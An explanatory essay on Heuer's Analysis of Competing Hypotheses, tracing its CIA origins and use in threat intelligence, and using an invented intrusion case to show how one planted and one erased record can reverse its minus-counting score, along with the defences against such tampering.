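# How planted and erased evidence can exploit the disconfirmation rule in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

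## What is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, and how does it rank explanations?

Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a method for choosing between rival explanations of the same facts. The analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, marks where each piece of evidence contradicts each explanation, and ranks first the explanation with the least evidence against it. Evidence that supports an explanation has almost no effect on its rank. Richards J. Heuer Jr., an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), devised the method for intelligence analysts, and security teams have since adopted it to explain suspicious activity on computer networks. In security work, the culprit may have had access to the records that go into the table, so it matters a lot which records can change the ranking.

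### Heuer and the Nosenko case

Heuer studied philosophy, joined the CIA in 1951 and worked in operations for 24 years before moving to analysis in 1975. *Richards J. Heuer Jr. (1927–2018)*, a September 2018 CIA obituary by former CIA analyst James B. Bruce, traces ACH to a long dispute over Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet KGB officer who had defected to the United States. Tennent Bagley, his case officer, believed that the KGB had sent Nosenko to mislead the Americans, and argued this in a dossier nicknamed the "Thousand Pager". Bruce Solie, of the CIA's Office of Security, argued that the defection was genuine.

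Heuer read Bagley's case and found it persuasive, then later read Solie's and changed his mind. It troubled him that two opposite arguments, each apparently built on evidence, had both convinced him, since one had to be wrong. When he reread them, he decided that both were like lawyers' briefs, in which Bagley and Solie had each picked the evidence that suited their side. He worked out ACH in the decade or so after his move.

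Heuer (1999) set out Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in the eighth chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a collection of updated articles he had written for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986. The chapter opens with his description of how most analysts work. They pick the answer that intuition favours and check whether the evidence fits it. If it fits, they stop. If it doesn't, they either dismiss the evidence as misleading or repeat the process with another answer. Decision analysts call this satisficing, which means taking the first solution that seems good enough. Analysts who satisfice can usually find supporting evidence, but they don't notice that most of it also fits the rival answers they never examined.

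### The eight steps

Heuer's remedy is to make all the candidates compete at once. Few people can hold five hypotheses in their heads and test each against a dozen items of evidence, so the analyst does the work on paper:

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Assumptions belong on the list, and so do things that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but are missing.
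3. Draw up the matrix and judge which items help most in telling the hypotheses apart.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and take out the items that don't separate them.
5. Rank the hypotheses provisionally, by trying to disprove them.
6. Work out how far the ranking hangs on a few items, and what would follow if those items were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely each hypothesis is, including the losers.
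8. Name in advance the future events that would suggest the conclusion is mistaken.

On step 1, Heuer pointed out that an analyst who leaves the true explanation off the list cannot find it, though he thought more than seven hypotheses might be unmanageable. He also told analysts to keep a hypothesis that nobody had yet found evidence for until they had positive evidence against it. In step 6, analysts look for what Heuer called linchpins, the items whose removal or reinterpretation would change which hypothesis ranks first. He told analysts to ask at this step whether an opponent had manipulated their key evidence.

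### The matrix and diagnosticity

Each hypothesis has a column in the matrix and each item of evidence has a row. In each cell, the analyst records whether the item is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with the hypothesis, or not applicable (N/A). Heuer also accepted other notation, such as pluses, minuses and question marks.

Heuer was strict about the order of work. In step 3, the analyst works across the rows of the matrix, comparing each item of evidence with every hypothesis before moving to the next. The analyst waits until step 5 to work down the columns and see how each hypothesis has fared overall. Starting with the columns would bring back the old habit of picking a favourite and collecting evidence for it. Working across the rows makes the analyst ask whether each item also fits the rival hypotheses.

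Each row also shows an item's diagnosticity, which is how well it separates one hypothesis from another. Heuer's example is a fever. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but it does little to identify the illness because so many illnesses cause one. In a matrix with illnesses as columns, the fever row would be marked "consistent" in every column, and the doctor could delete it in step 4 without affecting the comparison.

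*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* also includes a worked matrix, with invented evidence, on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein's public statement has no diagnostic value, since he might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten and then do nothing. More frequent or longer radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do have diagnostic value, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning something than if it isn't. Another item carries a double minus against one of the three hypotheses, and Heuer called it a linchpin assumption because the conclusion in favour of the other two depends on it.

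Heuer also offered a numerical refinement, in which the analyst can estimate for each cell how probable the item would be if the hypothesis were true. Dividing the estimate for one hypothesis by the estimate for another gives the likelihood ratio, which measures diagnosticity directly. In a made-up example, if nine in ten patients run a fever with either of two illnesses, the ratio is 1 and the fever doesn't help the doctor choose between them. If nine in ten have a fever with the first illness and only one in ten with the second, the ratio is 9 and the fever strongly favors the first.

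In the ordinary version of ACH, analysts judge only whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, object that the method does not clearly define "consistency". An analyst could take it to mean how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, how likely the hypothesis is now that the evidence is in, or a feeling that the two go together. Two careful analysts could therefore fill in the same cell differently just because they interpret the word differently.

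### The inconsistency score

In step 5 Heuer told analysts to look at the minuses. The hypothesis with the fewest is probably the most likely, and the one with the most is probably the least likely. Later users turned this advice into arithmetic. In the version that Mandel and colleagues describe, the analyst rates every cell on a five-point scale:

- −2, highly inconsistent
- −1, inconsistent
- 0, neutral or not applicable
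- 1, consistent
- 2, highly consistent

The analyst then adds up the negative ratings for each hypothesis and ignores the rest (Dhami et al., 2019). Items can be weighted so that an important record counts for more than a trivial one (Dhami et al., 2019).

Write r(j,h) for the rating of item j under hypothesis h, and w(j) for the weight of item j. The inconsistency score of hypothesis h is then

I(h) = Σⱼ w(j) × max(0, −r(j,h))

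and the hypothesis with the lowest I(h) ranks first. The expression max(0, −r(j,h)) turns a rating of −2 into 2 penalty points and a rating of −1 into 1. It turns everything else into zero, so an item that fits a hypothesis perfectly has the same effect on its score as an item with no bearing on it at all.

Mandel and colleagues give an illustration with five items and two hypotheses. Hypothesis A has the ratings {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and hypothesis B has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. With every weight set to 1, the sum goes like this:

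| Item | Rating under A | Penalty to A | Rating under B | Penalty to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| **Inconsistency score** | | **2** | | **1** |

B ranks first. (Mandel and colleagues keep the minus signs, so their scores are −2 and −1, but the order is the same.) B wins even though it fits only one item, and weakly, while A strongly fits four of the five. Adding up all the ratings, including the positive ones, would give A 6 and B 0.

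Changing the weights doesn't move A ahead of B, because the fifth item is the only one that counts against either hypothesis, and it always counts twice as much against A. Without the fifth item, the hypotheses would tie at zero, and A's four strong ratings would still not count in its favor.

The formula describes what happens when people take the totals at face value. Heuer called the count of minuses a rough ranking, because some evidence matters more than other evidence and a plus or minus can't capture degrees of inconsistency. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," he wrote in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. He thought an analyst who disagreed with the matrix had left out some factor that was influencing the judgment, and should add it. So an analyst who followed Heuer closely could look at the table above, conclude that something had gone wrong, and keep A.

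The rule also doesn't account for how likely each hypothesis was before anyone looked at the evidence. Dhami et al. note that in some conditions, such as when the hypotheses start out far from equally likely, its results will therefore differ from those of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence.

### Why contradictions count and support does not

Heuer's reason for the rule is that anyone can draw up a long list of evidence consistent with almost any reasonable hypothesis. Such a list proves little, because the same evidence may also be consistent with other hypotheses. Hard evidence that clearly contradicts a reasonable hypothesis is much more difficult to find, and a single item may be enough to reject the hypothesis. Heuer took the principle from scientific method, in which, as he put it, researchers proceed by eliminating hypotheses and tentatively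 accept the ones they cannot refute.

He also meant the rule to correct people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Earlier in the book he recounts an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who showed people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence. They could propose other sequences and be told whether each one fit. Most people guessed something like "ascending even numbers" and proposed more ascending even numbers, all of which fit. The actual rule was any three ascending numbers, and only six of the 29 participants were right the first time they thought they had it. A sequence of ascending odd numbers would have exposed the mistake, but to test one, participants had to try to disprove their own guess.

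That experiment supports the scoring rule less well than it seems to. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from a misapplication of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that scientists can falsify a hypothesis but never prove it. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which a single black swan disproves. Analysts' hypotheses are mostly about particular events, such as whether a certain country is developing a nuclear weapon, and a single contrary item of evidence seldom rules one out. Heuer had already conceded much of this, writing that evidence in intelligence work usually has only a probabilistic relationship to the hypotheses, so the analyst can seldom eliminate one entirely. He still thought that this did not justify looking for confirmation.

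Heuer seems to be right on that last point, which is a good reason to search for contradictions but a much weaker reason to score support at zero. His complaint was about evidence that fits every hypothesis, like the fever. In the five-item illustration, items 1, 2 and 4 fit A strongly and are neutral towards B, so they separate the two hypotheses and favour A. The score discards them along with evidence that fits both, because the analyst rated them neutral under B rather than inconsistent with it.

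### From the CIA to security teams

ACH first became known within the CIA through a course on deception analysis, which Heuer helped design after a 1984 conference on the subject. Bruce recalls in the CIA obituary that, soon after the first course, one of its graduates used the method to show that Libya had fooled American analysts into believing an accidental fire had destroyed its chemical weapons plant at Rabta. This is a colleague's recollection in a memorial article, so it deserves some caution, but it shows that the method's early users hoped it would help them detect deception.

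Intelligence agencies adopted ACH more widely after two intelligence failures, the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. According to Mandel and colleagues, a 2004 US law required American agencies to use structured analytic techniques, a family of step-by-step methods that includes ACH. The US government's 2009 *Tradecraft Primer* and a 2013 UK Ministry of Defence handbook both include ACH. The American primer calls it highly effective with large amounts of data but cites no evidence. RAND, a research organisation, found that the agencies had made little effort to assess whether such techniques improved analysis.

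Threat intelligence, the branch of computer security that studies who attacks networks and how, then adopted the method. The field took its analytic methods from the intelligence agencies, and Packt's *Critical thinking and reasoning in cyber threat intelligence*, part of a textbook for practitioners, credits Heuer by name. Stirparo (2017), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)*, explained the eight steps to readers of the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news site. He recommended grading each item's credibility and relevance as high, medium or low, and, like Heuer, left the final judgment to the analyst. His example was a matrix by Scott J. Roberts on whether the Republican National Committee and the Trump campaign had suffered attacks similar to those on the Democratic National Committee.

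Examiners and trainers have since made ACH a standard part of threat intelligence work. CREST (2022), an industry body that certifies security professionals, includes it in the syllabus for its threat intelligence analyst exam. An older edition of the SANS Institute's *FOR578 Brochure*, for a threat intelligence course, lists the topic "ACH for Intrusions", and in March 2026 SANS was still offering ACH as a technique for analysts to practise in groups. BSides Las Vegas' *Thinking Outside the SOC* (2025), a security conference talk given that August, recommended ACH to overloaded analysts whose adversaries use active deception.

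There is less evidence linking ACH to incident response, the work of investigating and containing a break-in. A training catalogue run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, includes a commercial course that covers ACH and how findings reach the teams that hunt for intruders and respond to incidents. All of this is evidence that people who investigate intrusions are taught the method, but it is weak evidence of how often responders fill in a matrix during an incident.

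The matrix needs at least two columns, one for each hypothesis. Suppose that an administrator's account signs in at night and copies a large number of files to a server outside the company. The intrusion hypothesis is that an unauthorised party caused the activity. The benign hypothesis is that the activity was authorised or harmless, such as an engineer moving a backup. A real investigation would split both hypotheses further, but two are enough to show how the ranking works. In this example, the intrusion hypothesis is true.

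The sign-in and the copying fit both hypotheses about equally well, so, like the fever, they do little to separate them. The ranking will depend on the few records that contradict one hypothesis or the other, and some of those may be stored on machines the intruder already controls.

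## Why can one planted item and one erased item reverse the ranking?

An inconsistency score is a sum of penalties. An intruder who removes a penalty from the benign hypothesis and adds one to the intrusion hypothesis can therefore swap their order if the changes are large enough. The example below uses invented records and ratings, with every item given a weight of 1, to show how large the changes need to be.

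### A constructed case

An investigator is looking into the administrator's account that signed in at night and copied files. Closer inspection turns up details that suit an intruder better than an engineer on backup duty. The account packed sensitive files into an archive and sent data to a server that nobody at the company recognises, and the company's register of approved work has no entry for the job. The investigator rates five items on the scale from −2 to +2:

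| Item | Intrusion | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| E1: login at an odd hour | +1 | 0 |
| E2: archive of sensitive files | +2 | −1 |
| E3: transfer to an unknown host | +2 | −2 |
| E4: no approval on file | +1 | −1 |
| E5: ordinary administration tool used | +1 | +1 |
| **Inconsistency score** | **0** | **4** |

No item contradicts the intrusion hypothesis, so its score is 0. The benign hypothesis gets 1 point from the archive, 2 from the transfer and 1 from the missing approval, for a total of 4. Intrusion has the lower score, so it correctly ranks first.

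If the intruder erases the transfer record, E3, the benign hypothesis loses its largest penalty and its score falls to 2. Intrusion still ranks first, with a score of 0.

Suppose instead that the intruder leaves E3 alone and plants an approval for the job, E6, which the investigator rates −2 under intrusion and +2 under benign. The register can't both contain an approval and lack one, so E6 replaces E4. Intrusion now scores 2 and benign scores 3, so intrusion still ranks first.

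If the intruder does both, the scores are 2 against 1 and the benign hypothesis ranks first.

| Records in the matrix | Intrusion score | Benign score | Margin | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0 | 4 | 4 | Intrusion |
| E3 erased | 0 | 2 | 2 | Intrusion |
| E6 planted, replacing E4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Intrusion |
| Both changes | 2 | 1 | −1 | Benign |

The example resembles what people recommend for real investigations. *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making* proposes a repeated form of ACH for incident response, partly because it can steer investigators towards evidence that would unequivocally disprove a hypothesis. An investigator who followed that advice would welcome evidence like E6.

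### The margin

The margin in the table is the benign hypothesis's score minus the intrusion hypothesis's score:

M = I(benign) − I(intrusion)

Intrusion ranks first when M is positive, benign ranks first when M is negative, and they tie when M is zero. Each score is a sum over items, so M is too, with one contribution from each item. The archive contributes 1, the transfer 2 and the missing approval 1. The odd-hour login and the administration tool contribute 0, and the planted approval contributes −2.

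Erasing E3 therefore takes 2 off the margin. Planting E6 takes off 3, because it puts a 2-point penalty on intrusion and removes the 1-point penalty that E4 put on the benign hypothesis. The two changes add up, so the margin M falls from 4 to 4 − 2 − 3 = −1. If the investigator mistakenly left E4 ("no approval on file") in the matrix beside the approval, M would be 0 and the hypotheses would tie.

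In this case, planting alone can reverse the ranking, but erasing alone cannot. Erasing records that contradict the benign hypothesis can only lower its score, and no score can fall below zero. Nothing in the untouched matrix contradicts intrusion, so an intruder who only erased records could at best produce a tie. Even a tie is impossible here, because E4 is the absence of a record and cannot be erased. With E2 and E3 both gone, intrusion would score 0 and the benign hypothesis 1. Planting can raise the intrusion score and can also fill a suspicious gap. A second planted item with a −2 against intrusion would make the scores 4 for intrusion and 3 for the benign hypothesis, without any erasing.

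Planting has a drawback for the intruder, because the planted record stays in the matrix, where the investigator can examine it. Heuer's sixth step is to search for linchpins. The untouched matrix has none, since the investigator could remove any two rows and intrusion would still rank first. Removing rows doesn't test the effect of added evidence, though, and most of the damage here comes from an addition. In the tampered matrix E6 is a linchpin, because without it the scores are 0 against 1 and intrusion leads. An investigator who carries out step 6 carefully will therefore check the approval.

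The erased transfer record is harder to catch this way. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer told analysts to ask at this step whether their evidence might be incomplete, but the scores don't show which row is missing. His advice to list evidence that should be visible but isn't could help or backfire. If the investigator finds a gap in the traffic logs, it may count against the benign hypothesis. If the logs look complete, the investigator may add a row for "no data left the network" and mark it −1 under intrusion. After both changes, the scores would then be 3 against 1, which is worse than if nobody had thought about the missing transfer.

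As a safeguard, Heuer wanted analysts to ask why they were not seeing something, and he listed concealment among the possible reasons. McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, reports that performance improves when an analysis includes negative evidence as well as positive observations. But his work concerns probabilistic models, in which the analyst has to say how likely an absence is under each hypothesis. In an ACH matrix, an analyst can enter −1 without asking that question, and the score alone does not show the omission.

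### Why the supporting evidence can stay

An intruder who wants to beat this score has very few records to worry about. Removing the odd-hour login or the administration tool would gain nothing, because neither contributes to M. The archive's +2 under intrusion doesn't count either. Its −1 under the benign hypothesis does, but the intruder can beat the score without removing it.

*Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) describes a program that sorts possible observations by how much more likely each one is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. This identifies the observations a deceiver must hide, those worth faking, and those with no value either way. In the constructed case, the transfer record is one to hide, the approval is one to fake, and the administration tool has no value. If intruders sign in at odd hours somewhat more often than engineers do, the odd-hour login is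 weak evidence of intrusion, and a deceiver who expected a careful investigator would want to erase it. But like the administration tool, the login has no value in the inconsistency score, so an intruder facing this score has less to hide than one facing a good probabilistic analysis.

More evidence for intrusion cannot restore the original ranking either. Suppose the investigator finds ten more items, each rated +2 under intrusion and 0 under benign, such as reports that a criminal group was stealing this kind of file from similar companies that month. The scores stay at 2 against 1, because the formula turns every positive rating into zero. Intrusion can regain first place only if the investigator finds something else that contradicts the benign hypothesis, or finds a reason to doubt E6.

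With only two hypotheses, evidence that favours one counts against the other to some degree. If those reports are more likely under intrusion than under the benign hypothesis, a strict rater would therefore give the benign hypothesis a −1 for each, and could object that the investigator has filled in the cells badly. But the scale also allows "neutral", and because the method leaves "consistency" undefined, as Mandel and colleagues complain, the choice is the rater's. How exposed an investigation is to this kind of tampering therefore depends partly on how readily the investigator gives minus ratings.

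*Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis* (Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, 2006) describes nearly the same pair of moves. A deceiver might simulate strong indicators of a false hypothesis, or suppress the indicators that would best identify the true one. An analyst who relies only on strongly diagnostic items may then reach the wrong conclusion. The paper argues this against the advice in step 4 to delete items with little diagnostic value. In its invented example, the strong items alone firmly favour one of two hypotheses, but adding four weak items makes that hypothesis less likely, which could be a sign of deception.

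Keeping the weak items is sensible advice, but it helps here only if the scoring also changes. The odd-hour login and the administration tool were in the matrix throughout and added nothing to either score.

### What happens if support counts too

The obvious remedy is to add up all the ratings, positive and negative, but the two changes together still eliminate intrusion's lead. In the untouched matrix, intrusion scores 7 and benign scores −3, a lead of 10 points. Erasing E3 alone changes the scores to 5 and −1, and planting E6 alone changes them to 4 and 0. With both changes, the hypotheses tie at 2.

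The full tally therefore turns the false ranking into a tie. A tie is better than a wrong answer because it should send the investigator back for more records, but it doesn't recover the truth. The 10-point lead disappears because the full tally gives more weight to the forgery as well as to the other evidence. E6 shifts the inconsistency score by 2 points in the intruder's favor but shifts the full tally by 4, because its +2 under the benign hypothesis now counts as well as its −2 under intrusion. Losing E3 reduces the lead by 4 points instead of 2, and losing E4 reduces it by 2 instead of 1. The remaining lead is 10 − 4 − 4 − 2 = 0.

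The full tally, unlike the inconsistency score, counts later supporting evidence. One more genuine item scored +2 under intrusion and 0 under benign would correctly break the tie in favor of intrusion. But the intruder could also plant routine-looking records scored 0 under intrusion and +1 under benign. Two such records would change the tally from a 2–2 tie to 2 for intrusion and 4 for benign, but would not change the inconsistency score. Heuer's complaint about long lists of consistent evidence is stronger when an interested party can add to the list.

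Many analysts seem to count supporting evidence despite their training. In an experiment reported in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), 19 of the 25 analysts trained in ACH used both consistent and inconsistent evidence to reach their conclusions, and only five used inconsistent evidence alone. If investigators behave the same way, tampering on this scale might leave more of them undecided than confidently wrong. This is a guess, because the experiment's scenario ruled out false records by giving the source a truth serum.

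No other way of combining the ratings would solve the problem. In an honest version of the case, an engineer with a genuine approval packs sensitive files into an archive at an odd hour, uses an ordinary tool and sends nothing to an unknown server. The investigator's matrix would contain E1, E2, E5 and E6, with the same ratings as in the tampered case. Any rule that uses only the ratings and weights must therefore rank the hypotheses the same way in both cases, and if it puts one hypothesis first, it is wrong in one of them. Where genuine approvals vastly outnumber forged ones, "benign" may even be the sensible conclusion. To tell the cases apart, the investigator needs to know something about the records themselves.

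### The assumption that has no row

The −2 beside the planted approval depends on an assumption. An approval counts against intrusion only if it is authentic, meaning that somebody entitled to approve the job really did so. Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. If an intruder did this, and the register contains only genuine approvals, then the register contains no approval for the job.
2. The register contains an approval for the job.
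3. So either no intruder did this, or the register contains something other than genuine approvals.

The matrix counts the whole contradiction against the intrusion hypothesis. It has no row or column for whether the register is authentic, so it attributes none of the contradiction to a false register. Erasing the record exploits a similar assumption, because a log without a transfer shows that no transfer took place only if the log is complete.

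This is an old problem in the philosophy of science. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment can never refute a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist has to combine it with many other beliefs, including some about how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those beliefs is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. Gillies, in *Philosophy of Science in the Twentieth Century*, calls this the Duhem thesis.

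One of Duhem's examples concerns the direction in which the waves of polarised light vibrate, about which the physicist F. E. Neumann had proposed a hypothesis. O. Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, two suitably arranged beams should produce light and dark bands. He also assumed that a photographic plate shows how intense the light is, and that intensity depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. When he ran the experiment, the predicted bands did not appear, which seemed to refute Neumann, but Henri Poincaré showed that a physicist could keep Neumann's hypothesis by giving up the assumption about kinetic energy. Duhem wrote that a physicist who blames the hypothesis alone is vouching for everything else, and "the validity of his conclusion is as great as the validity of his confidence."

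Duhem thought this was a serious difficulty only in physics. Later philosophers have tended to think it applies to testing theories in every field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*.

The investigator relies on the approval register as Wiener relied on the photographic plate, but the register's trustworthiness depends heavily on whether the hypothesis being tested is true. An intruder with an administrator's account may be able to write in the register and has a reason to, whereas whether Neumann was right had no effect on how the plate darkened. Pope and colleagues observe more generally that physical processes don't try to deceive the people studying them. The assumption behind E6 is therefore least safe when the intrusion hypothesis is true, which is when the −2 does the most harm.

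Heuer wanted assumptions on the list, but giving this one its own row would probably make the result worse. "The approval register is intact" fits the benign hypothesis better than it fits an intrusion by someone with administrator rights, so the investigator might well mark it −1 under intrusion, raising that score from 2 to 3. The extra row would be added to the others, when authenticity should determine how much the E6 row counts.

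Doubt about whether an item is genuine fits naturally in the item's weight. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) describes a version of ACH in which the analyst judges the credibility of each item before rating its consistency with the hypotheses. Heuer also suggested an optional scale for how easily someone could conceal or fake an item. If E6 has weight w and the other items keep a weight of 1, intrusion scores 2w against 1 after both changes, so any weight below one half puts it back in first place.

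This works only if the investigator singles out the right record. Suppose the archive and the approval both come from systems the intruder could reach, and the investigator halves the weight of both as a precaution. The scores become 1 against 0.5, and the benign hypothesis still leads, because reducing every weight by the same factor narrows the gap between the scores without changing their order.

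### When the reversal fails

Together, the two changes reduce the margin by 5 points, so they fail to reverse the ranking whenever the original margin is larger than 5. Two more items scored −1 under the benign hypothesis, or one more scored −2, would make the margin large enough, as long as the intruder could not tamper with them. The scores after tampering would then be 3 for the benign hypothesis and 2 for its rival. A single extra −1 would only produce a tie.

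The extra items need to be independent of the ones the intruder controls. If six contradictions of the benign hypothesis all come from one log, whoever can alter that log can remove all six. An independent record that the suspected intruder could not change helps much more. An outside provider's record of the transfer would restore E3 and make the scores 2 against 3. A protected copy of the register, with no approval in it, would discredit E6 and restore E4, making the scores 0 against 2. With either record alone, intrusion would again rank first, even if the other piece of tampering went undiscovered. Stech and Elsässer note that a large deception has to affect many events, over time and through different means of collection, and they expect it to leave some giveaways. The intruder in the constructed case has a much easier task because there are only two records to tamper with.

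The reversal also fails if the investigator rates the planted item, E6, as less inconsistent with intrusion than −2. At −1, the two hypotheses tie at 1, and at 0, intrusion ranks first with 0 against 1. There are good reasons to choose a weaker rating, since an approval for some job on that night doesn't show that this was the job, and an intruder could have used a stolen account while approved work was going on. An investigator using Heuer's numerical version of the method would have to estimate how probable such an approval is if an intruder could write in the register. The answer may be "fairly probable", which would make a −2 hard to defend.

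Finally, the tampering may fail if the hypothesis allows for it. Heuer called the exact wording of the hypotheses "obviously critical" to the conclusions an analyst can draw. His example was India's 1998 nuclear tests, which came after US intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term. He argued that an analyst using ACH would certainly have listed the hypothesis that India was planning a test and would conceal the preparations. That hypothesis predicts an absence of visible preparations, so the absence doesn't count against it.

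The investigator can do the same with a third column, "an unauthorised party did this and altered the records". A false approval fits that hypothesis, so E6 does not count against it. The scores in the tampered matrix are then 2 for plain intrusion, 1 for benign and 0 for intrusion with altered records, which ranks first. Without the third column, the investigator is treating the last remaining hypothesis as proved, which Duhem warned against. Eliminating the other hypotheses proves the remaining one only if the list was complete, and Duhem thought physicists could never be sure of that. Light, for example, had seemed to be either particles or waves in a medium, until James Clerk Maxwell showed that it might equally well be an electrical disturbance.

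However, the third column's hypothesis includes tampering, so it can fit almost any record that seems to clear the intruder, and the inconsistency score doesn't penalize this flexibility. In the version of the case without tampering, where the approval is genuine, this hypothesis would still score 0 and the benign hypothesis 1, so the investigator would look for an intruder who didn't exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts two cases in which astronomers kept a theory and questioned an assumption instead. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, they questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also strayed, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but that proposal failed, and a satisfactory explanation had to wait for Einstein's general theory of relativity.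 *Duhem and Holism* (Ivanova, 2021) explains that Duhem held that no rule can settle in advance whether to blame the hypothesis or an assumption behind the test, and that he left the decision to the scientist's intuition. Later philosophers have suggested more definite ways of locating the error.

In the search for Neptune, Adams and Leverrier calculated where the extra planet had to be, which told observers where to look. An investigator who suspects a forged approval can likewise work out what traces the forgery should have left and look for them.

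## What did the method's author and his critics say about deception?

Heuer expected opponents to tamper with evidence, and his instructions for ACH give the analyst several chances to catch a forgery like the planted approval. Later critics thought the method needed stronger protection, and some argued that it could make an analyst easier to fool.

### Heuer's safeguards

Heuer used deception as his example of a hypothesis that analysts reject too early because they see no sign of it. An opponent who has planned a deception well won't leave signs that are easy to find, so not seeing any proves little. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he told analysts to keep the possibility until they had disproved it, or at least until they had searched for it systematically and found nothing. Before writing "there is no evidence that" something happened, an analyst should ask whether they could realistically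 expect to see such evidence. For example, an investigator about to report no evidence of data leaving the network would have to ask whether an intruder could have edited the traffic logs.

Heuer's optional scale for how easily someone could fake an item can also record how much incentive they had to do it. In step 6, he wanted analysts to consider the motive, opportunity, means, costs and benefits of deception from the viewpoint of the opponent's deception planner. He also suggested going back to original source material instead of relying on someone's interpretation. In the running example, these questions lead quickly to the approval register, because an intruder with an administrator's account has a reason to write in it and may be able to.

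An investigator who only counts minuses does none of this. The inconsistency score doesn't account for who could have altered a record, and Heuer offered the count only as a rough ranking that the analyst could overrule. The reversal in the running example is therefore a failure of the score, and a failure of Heuer's whole method only if his other safeguards don't catch it.

An analyst following Heuer's advice could easily miss a deception. Heuer offered the faking scale for cases where deception is a serious issue, and the deception-planner questions for cases where there is any concern about it. An analyst with no such concern will skip both, and a good deception prevents that concern. Heuer also gave no rule for combining the faking scale with the pluses and minuses, so an analyst could mark the approval as easy to fake and still count its full −2 against intrusion.

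### Heuer's earlier work on deception

Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), published eighteen years before his book with the ACH chapter, used laboratory psychology to explain why deception works so well. Several of the habits it described would weaken the safeguards he later proposed.

People tend to make a yes-or-no decision about doubtful evidence. If a report has an 80 percent chance of being accurate, they tend either to ignore it completely or to reason as though it were certain. An investigator who decides that the approval is "probably genuine" may therefore give it the same −2 as an approval that nobody could have forged.

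People also overlook what is missing. In an experiment by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, one group saw a full diagram of the ways a system could fail and another saw a version with parts left out. The second group missed omissions that should have been easy to spot, and their judgments suffered. Heuer concluded that withholding information is less risky for deceivers than supplying false information. Likewise, in the running example, anyone can check the planted approval because it is in the matrix, but the erased transfer isn't there to check.

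Finding the forgery may not undo its effect on the investigator either. In another experiment, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received feedback unrelated to their performance. They went on believing they were good or bad at the task even after the experimenters told them the feedback was meaningless. The matrix has an advantage over memory here, because deleting the approval's row removes all of its effect on the score.

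Heuer's main conclusion was that reinforcing what a target already believes is far easier than changing the target's mind. In one of his examples, British intelligence tried to discredit a German agent it had turned, so that its other double agents would look more credible. The Germans refused to believe that the agent had changed sides, however blatantly he behaved. If most odd-hour logins at a company turn out to be harmless, an investigator probably already leans towards the benign hypothesis, and the approval only has to confirm it.

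But Heuer was just as worried about analysts who see deception everywhere. Deception is an attractive explanation because it is orderly, and spotting it makes the analyst look clever. Almost any evidence can fit it, so he thought the hypothesis was "almost immune to disconfirmation" once an analyst had assumed it. He blamed this for the CIA's trouble over Nosenko. This view is hard to reconcile with his later advice to keep the deception hypothesis until something disproves it, because a rule that counts contradictions will never rule out a hypothesis that nothing can contradict. Heuer's solution was a systematic search, but he didn't say how thorough it has to be.

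Most of this comes from laboratory experiments, and Heuer acknowledged the problem of applying them to real intelligence work. He had discussed the findings with experienced analysts, who broadly agreed that they applied. He had also repeated several of the experiments informally in class.

### The krypton example

Stech and Elsässer, who worked at the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, feared that ACH could make analysts more susceptible to deception. As they summarised the method, the analyst judges how likely each hypothesis is given the evidence. They objected that this doesn't direct attention to the false-positive rate, or how often the same evidence appears when the hypothesis is false. A deceiver can exploit this by simulating evidence that often accompanies an activity but can also occur without it.

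In their example, an analyst detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. The analyst knows krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment and concludes that the country probably has a nuclear weapons programme. But engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so krypton may be common in a country full of pipelines even without any enrichment.

Bayes' theorem shows how much this matters. If H is the hypothesis and E the evidence, then

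P(H|E) = P(E|H)P(H) / [P(E|H)P(H) + P(E|not H)P(not H)]

Stech and Elsässer give no figures, so suppose the analyst starts with a 10 percent probability of enrichment, and an enrichment programme would produce detectable krypton 90 percent of the time. If krypton turned up only 5 percent of the time without enrichment, finding it would raise the probability of enrichment to 67 percent. If it turned up 60 percent of the time without enrichment because of the pipelines, the probability would rise only to 14 percent. A government might also release krypton on purpose, as a cheap way to deter its neighbours.

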